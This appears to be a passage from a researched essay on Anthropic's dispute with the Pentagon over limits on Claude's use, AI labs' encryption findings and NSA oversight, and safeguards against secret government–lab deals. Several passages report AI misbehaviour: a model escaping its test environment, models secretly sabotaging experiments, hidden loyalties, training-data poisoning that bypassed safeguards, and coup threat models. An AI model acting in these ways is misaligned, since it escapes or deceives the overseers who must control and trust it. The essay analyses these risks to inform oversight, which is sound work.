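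Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering. He argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

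At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a fuller case for the government on behalf of the America First Policy Institute. He accepted that a company could criticise the government or decline its business. He argued, however, that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty about operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

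A democratic argument also supports the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI lab. The argument's weakness is that a promise to use AI lawfully depends on who decides what is lawful, and under STELLARWIND government lawyers decided that in secret. Anthropic's two limits would have applied whatever the lawyers concluded, although the company would have struggled to detect a breach.

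### The ultimatum and the label

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He said the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused. This label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage, and officials usually reserve it for foreign adversaries. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which he thought would let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

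Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

The military apparently did not stop using Claude immediately. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed only that it had used such tools and that humans made the final decisions. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first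 day of the war. He said he did not know. His answer fits the court's finding that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

### The firms that accepted "lawful use"

OpenAI reportedly finalised its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

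The agreements cover networks that handle secret and top secret information. The Pentagon did not tell DefenseScoop whether all eight companies already had permission to operate on them. It said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil in the platform's first five months. GenAI.mil handles only unclassified material.

Michael said the Pentagon had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Before the dispute, Anthropic was the only one of the platform's original partners whose models were used on classified work. Lauren Kahn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that the expansion was necessary and overdue. She thought having several models would help staff learn each one's strengths and faults, but that staff also needed training not to trust the models too much.

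It is unclear how OpenAI's three prohibitions fit with Hegseth's order that every contract allow any lawful use. OpenAI's contract may prohibit only what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids, in which case OpenAI conceded more than its statement suggests. Or the Pentagon may have accepted terms from OpenAI that were close to those it refused from Anthropic. The Intercept's report on the contracts does not settle the question. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, said that the contracts cast doubt on the limits the labs claim to have set.

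### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because the Pentagon had used two different laws to exclude it. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside national-security systems. In court, the government backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

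The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She pointed out that after the ban, the Pentagon had continued to negotiate with Anthropic and told it "we are very close here". She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else.

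The case in Washington concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports the main reason. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered both necessary and allowed under its contract.

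Anthropic cannot access models already in use, but this does not fully answer that fear, because a company could still train the next version to refuse certain tasks. Any AI lab could do the same, including those that agreed to "lawful use". The government's case against Anthropic in particular therefore depends on whether the company's public refusal made such conduct more likely. Amodei had stated the limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon leave, which is some evidence that it did not.

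The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not responded by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

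The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Alan Rozenshtein, who wrote about "surveillance intermediaries", also filed one.

Qwest's former chief executive never proved that the NSA had punished his company for refusing a request, whereas Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic publicly. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label while the case continued, and called the possible loss a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

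### The encryption findings

While Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, it was also sharing secrets with the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use.

The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes practical.

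Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the government promptly and worked closely with it on "what to disclose and when".

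The companies did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Publishing details of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, which is an ordinary reason for such secrecy. But the secrecy also means that for an unknown period, probably months, two companies and some officials knew about a problem that other users of the same cryptography were unaware of.

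### Reports of a pause and secret vetting

The statement did not mention any government request to stop the research. But it endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests the companies and officials had argued about a slowdown.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that private talks between the Trump administration and the labs had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China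 might steal the work. The next day, a Reuters story published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) added details from two unnamed people.

The main claims have different amounts of support:

| Claim | Who reported it, and on what basis | Response on the record |
|---|---|---|
| The government asked labs to pause the research | VandeHei, without describing sources; Geo News, from two unnamed people | The NSA did not say whether it had |
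| Anthropic paused in October and Google in November | Geo News, from unnamed people, only one of whom gave Anthropic's date | Neither company commented |
| The NSA proposed requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and a first look at major findings | Geo News, from two unnamed people | Altman said the government was right to decide who sees such work |
| The government quietly vets unreleased models and has "rejected or pulled back" several | VandeHei, without describing sources | None in either report |

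The claim about a pause is the best supported of these. The New York Times had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI paused at the NSA's request, although the outlets may have shared some sources. Geo News reported that all three labs had paused, but VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had.

On December 8 the NSA responded that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the labs to defend them against foreign intelligence services, which were targeting their models, research and staff (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency did not say whether it had asked firms to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). Its statement does not rule out such a request, because the NSA could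 believe that a pause in one field does not slow technology overall. The internet companies' denials of "direct access" in 2013 were similarly narrow.

Altman's comments are the strongest evidence on the record that the government is directing some of this work. In a podcast released on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide that it should control how such work is done. He did not say that OpenAI had paused anything at the NSA's request.

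If true, the claim about vetting would matter most, because officials would be holding back commercial products without the public knowing. VandeHei compared it to "a secret regulatory regime". But he did not name any models, and he did not say whether officials had blocked releases or persuaded labs to delay them, or what legal authority they had used. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether the labs were cooperating voluntarily or under compulsion.

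### Should the NSA see the findings first?

A pause gives organisations more time to replace weak cryptography before attackers learn how to exploit it. VandeHei argued that only the NSA has the staff and skills to test the most capable models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. He called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies could do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of the unnamed people in the Geo News report said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The other said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Reuters could not establish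 whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes. If it saw every important weakness first, it could exploit some before anyone else knew to fix them. Its apparent role in weakening Dual EC makes that a reasonable worry. Nobody has shown that it has used the labs' discoveries this way. In its public warning on December 2, the NSA urged people to move to cryptography that does not share the weaknesses, which is some evidence that it has not. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

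### What nobody has shown

No published document shows that an intelligence agency secretly owns an AI lab, the way the CIA and BND owned Crypto AG. Nobody has shown that any lab has built a backdoor into a model for an agency, or gives agencies its customers' conversations without legal orders.

The lack of evidence is more reassuring about some of these possibilities than others. A lab that received a directive to hand over foreign customers' conversations could not tell those customers, and the wider 2024 definition of a service provider makes such a directive more likely. A backdoor in a model might also be hard to find. Outsiders could examine Dual EC because its design was public, but the leading labs do not publish the inner workings of their best models.

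Even some of the companies involved cannot see how AI is used on classified networks. AT&T's managers and Crypto AG's chief executives knew they were helping intelligence agencies, though not always what the agencies did with the results. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon was using Claude but could not directly see how. The classified-network contracts that The Intercept is still waiting for may show what Google and xAI agreed to allow, but evidence of how the military uses the models would have to come from its own records or from people who have worked with them.

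## Which lessons carry over to AI labs

In most of the older cases, a company's secret help gave an agency information. AI can also do work for whoever controls it, so some researchers worry that a secret deal over AI could help a few people seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. The paper says heads of AI labs, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try.

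### How secret deals could concentrate power

A coup normally needs many helpers. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders and employees have to keep quiet, and any of them can refuse. In March 2004, for example, senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign over the STELLARWIND wiretapping programme, and President Bush gave up part of it. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could weaken this check:

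- An army, government or lab could replace its staff with AI systems that obey its leader, who would then need fewer people's consent.
- Someone could train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users while advancing one person's interests. If a lab used that model to build later ones, the loyalty could spread to them and eventually reach military systems.
- A few executives or officials could have exclusive access to models that can design weapons or hack into military networks. Labs would probably not release such models to the public, for good safety reasons.

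These dangers can reinforce each other. An executive with sole access to the best models could use them to hide a loyalty from outside auditors working with weaker tools. A secret agreement with officials would make this easier, because legislators and most of the lab's staff could not object to what they didn't know about.

The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and hacking, and it is stronger if one lab gets far ahead of the rest. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that in the four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would produce three years of progress at recent rates. A lab only four months ahead of its rivals would then have an enormous lead. But the report also mentions trends that work against such a lead. Its data on the most expensive models include only four groups from 2000 to 2020 and more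 than twenty since then, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year.

A government might not have to ask for a hidden loyalty. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* suggests that a lab might give the executive branch what it wants without being asked, hoping to get its models approved faster. Two telephone companies did something somewhat similar after September 11, when they asked the NSA how they could help before President Bush had authorised anything.

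None of the older cases led to a coup. The closest was the NSA's watch list of antiwar and civil rights activists, which agencies used to monitor people. These cases are good evidence that companies and agencies can hide an arrangement for decades, but they don't test the later steps of the argument.

### Five lessons from the older cases

A few executives can commit a whole company to secret work. ITT's president made the decision for his firm in 1945, and only one member of Crypto AG's board knew about the CIA's role. The clearest exception is an unidentified telephone company whose chief executive agreed to help the NSA in 2002 but whose general counsel later declined. The general counsel could do that only because someone had shared the secret. This lesson seems to apply fully to AI labs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) found that senior people, such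 as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still make the labs' most important decisions.

Official assurances and legal immunity make it easier for a company to agree to help. The telegraph companies relied for 26 years on promises from two defence secretaries, and the 2008 immunity law gave telephone companies reason to hope that Congress would grant them immunity again. But one internet provider stayed out of STELLARWIND because of the legal risk, and others asked for assurances because they already had doubts. An AI lab that accepts "any lawful use" is also relying on the government's word. A lab can reject those terms, as Anthropic did, but the government's response gives other labs a reason to accept them.

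Secret help often comes to light years later, through someone who was not supposed to know the whole story. Mark Klein worked out part of AT&T's role from the cables he maintained. Insiders sometimes talk too, as they did about RSA's contract. News about the AI labs has come out faster. The Pentagon contracts of July 2025 became public 14 months later, and reports of a pause in code-breaking research appeared about two months after it reportedly began. Labs may be worse at keeping secrets than telephone companies were, but this comparison leaves out any arrangements they have kept hidden.

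Courts and Congress have often approved secret practices after the fact. The FISA Court approved STELLARWIND's collection of internet metadata in 2004, and Congress authorised similar surveillance of messages under Section 702 in 2008. There are important exceptions. Congress did not pass the 1948 amendment that would have helped legalise the telegram programme, and it restricted wiretapping in 1978, although the telegram programme had ended three years earlier. Lawmakers may find it easier to restrict a programme that has ended than one that agencies still depend on. If so, the labs' military work will become harder to limit as more of the Pentagon relies on it.

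Other people can take over a secret weakness, as an intruder did with Juniper's firewalls. Swiss intelligence also learned to exploit Crypto AG's weak machines. But nobody has shown that an outsider found the secret number behind the NSA's original Dual EC points, so a carefully designed backdoor may remain exclusive as long as nobody can alter the product.

An outsider has already tampered with an AI model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a security researcher who, working alone, planted text in public code that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used for training. The text let users get around the resulting model's safeguards. An intelligence service could do much more, and a backdoor that a lab built for one government would be an obvious target for another.

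### How AI differs from cables and cipher machines

The older programmes needed clerks, couriers, engineers and analysts. A future one might need far fewer people, because AI could write the software and read the messages. Under Grimes's formula, having fewer insiders would lower the risk of exposure.

Pistillo and colleagues collected figures on how much research AI labs have already delegated to AI. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, and wrote more than 90 percent of the code the company added. Automated monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work each week as potentially harmful, and people reviewed about 50. Someone who wanted to slip a hidden change into a model would therefore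 face few human reviewers, though the automated monitors might still catch it.

People still decide whether to release a model or begin an expensive training run. According to Pistillo and colleagues, labs expect AI to be developing its successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. The labs choose how to measure their progress toward this and what to publish about it, so outsiders cannot easily check that progress or compare labs.

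AI can also act on what it finds. The equipment in AT&T's secret room copied and analysed messages, whereas an AI agent can break into a computer. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model recently escaped from its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An official with secret access to such a model might be able to do serious damage without asking another agency for help.

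AI is harder to misuse in secret, partly because exclusive access may not last long. Chinese models may be only about 90 days behind American ones. Davidson and colleagues also note that DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can download, came close to the best models of its time with relatively little computing power. But if AI research speeds up as much as Davidson thinks possible, even a 90-day lead could give a lab or government a dangerous advantage.

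AI researchers also speak out more than telegraph clerks did. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. In September 2026 the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, largely prompted three senators to negotiate over a bipartisan safety bill, according to sources quoted in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But these people were warning about the dangers of AI, and staff on classified contracts would take a much greater legal risk by talking.

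Finally, a model may refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues want labs to train models to refuse to assist a coup and to alert independent people if someone asks for such help. But a lab can train a version that refuses very little, which the Pentagon apparently wanted from OpenAI. Models may also resist in ways nobody intended. Anthropic found that some models secretly sabotaged lab experiments they objected to, while others interfered openly. Governments, labs and the public could hardly rely on a model that behaves like this.

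### The case for keeping some things secret

Some AI capabilities are too dangerous to publish, such as a method for breaking encryption that people still use. Governments also have lawful reasons to hide what they can do, because a foreign spy who knows exactly how an agency intercepts messages can avoid interception.

Davidson and colleagues accept much of this. They would share dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies instead of making them public. Several government bodies would oversee military AI, and people who protect critical systems would get new hacking tools first. More than one group would watch those defenders, in case someone exploited a weakness instead of repairing it. That sensibly addresses the worry about the NSA seeing the labs' encryption findings first. But each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely.

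### Would the proposed safeguards have worked?

Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to make secret deals harder to abuse. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each would have exposed or stopped the older programmes, and how far it has got in law.

| Safeguard | SHAMROCK telegrams | AT&T's Room 641A | Crypto AG | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower laws | Unlikely | Possibly | No | California has a narrow law; the federal bill had not passed by August |
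| Publishing government terms | No | Yes, if it covered the NSA's letters | Only if it revealed the owners | Contracts come out case by case, through records requests |
| Briefing full committees | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, from 1993 | The Pentagon may still tell only committee leaders about a few programmes |
| A lawyer to argue against the government | No | No | No | Available in important FISA Court cases |
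| Independent checks for hidden loyalties | No | No | Possibly | Methods are immature; a House bill proposes audits |
| Expiry dates | Possibly | Partly | No | Section 702 lapsed, but collection continues |

California's whistleblower law for AI, part of an act called SB 53 that the governor signed in September 2025, would have helped almost nobody in these cases. The text in LegiScan's *CA SB53* sets several conditions:

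1. The employee's job must involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
2. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the act's own rules or poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk".
3. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.
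4. The risk must not come from "lawful activity of the federal government".
5. The employee must report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

A technician like Klein would have failed most of these tests. He maintained cables, secret surveillance does not usually cause 50 deaths in one incident, and the government insisted that its programme was lawful. He also took his documents to a digital rights group, which is not on the list. The act is more useful for the accidents it covers. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the lab must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also credited the act with giving staff a secure way to report concerns.

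The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, is broader. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Labs' confidentiality and severance agreements discourage such reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when two senators proposed adding a nearly identical version, which would also cover contractors, to the annual defence bill. In October three House members proposed protecting whistleblowers at any company the Federal Trade Commission regulates, as Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced.

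Even a broad law can protect only people who realise that something is wrong. Some of the telegraph employees thought they were helping the FBI. Crypto AG's former head of research realised something was wrong and told the Swiss police, but legal protection would not have helped the police prove his claim.

Publishing the terms of government deals would not have exposed the telegram programme, because the companies could not find a written agreement. The NSA did write to companies about STELLARWIND, and even the number of letters would have revealed a great deal. At Crypto AG, outsiders would have had to trace ownership through several intermediaries. Under SB 53, labs may redact parts of their published safety documents for national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, where possible, and keep the full text for five years. A similar rule for military contracts would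 at least let the public know what kind of information was missing.

Two bills from the summer of 2026 would require labs to disclose more, but mainly about their models. A model that passes a safety audit can still be used for an agency's secret work. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the bill on dangerous capabilities. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the other, which proposes audits and transparency reports.

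Davidson and colleagues also want labs to brief several legislators from every major party. The four congressional leaders who heard about STELLARWIND in October 2001 did not stop it. A full committee would have been more likely to include an opponent, but legislators who know about a programme may still not act. The chairmen of both Judiciary Committees knew about the telegram programme in 1948, and it continued. Switzerland's parliamentary overseers had the right to question intelligence officials, but a requirement that those officials report what they knew about Crypto AG would have helped more.

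A lawyer who argues against the government can challenge claims that a secret court would otherwise hear unopposed. This might have helped in Yahoo's case, where the government changed documents that Yahoo could not see. But a lawyer can do this only if there is a court case. The government did not ask a court to approve the telegram programme or, at the start, STELLARWIND, and Crypto AG's owners did not need a judge's permission to weaken their own machines. The labs' Pentagon contracts are agreements, so a judge will normally examine them only if someone sues.

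Independent checks for hidden loyalties are the safeguard most specific to AI, and they need far more access than a customer has. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to favour a particular politician in certain conversations and then tried to detect this. Questioning the models from outside revealed nothing unless the auditors already knew which politician to ask about, and even then it usually failed. Checking the training data worked much better. Similarly, the Swiss army's examination of a Crypto machine proved nothing, while an engineer inside the company found a serious flaw.

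Real examples of secret loyalties are hard to identify. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) mentions a publicly deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This shows that a model can give one person's views special weight, but not that anyone secretly trained it to serve that person. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, researchers also don't yet know whether they can remove a loyalty after detecting it.

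Banerjee and Aarne think that market pressure alone will not get better checks funded, and they want US intelligence agencies to test the labs' security. Such testing makes sense as a defence against foreign spies, but it would be a poor way to look for a backdoor that one of those agencies had requested. Some auditors would therefore have to be independent of the government as well as the lab.

Expiry dates work only if the right people have to approve a renewal. Bush could renew STELLARWIND himself, so its frequent deadlines gave Justice Department officials a chance to object in 2004 but did not involve Congress or the public. In the telegram programme, an expiry date on the assurances given to the companies in 1949 might have made them ask whether those assurances still held.

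Section 702 needed Congress to renew it, and it lapsed in June 2026 after attempts at a short extension failed "in bipartisan fashion", as ABC News put it in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blamed President Trump for tying renewal to a voting bill he could not pass. If Congress restores the law with a warrant requirement, the requirement would protect only Americans, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, so AI labs' foreign customers would not benefit.
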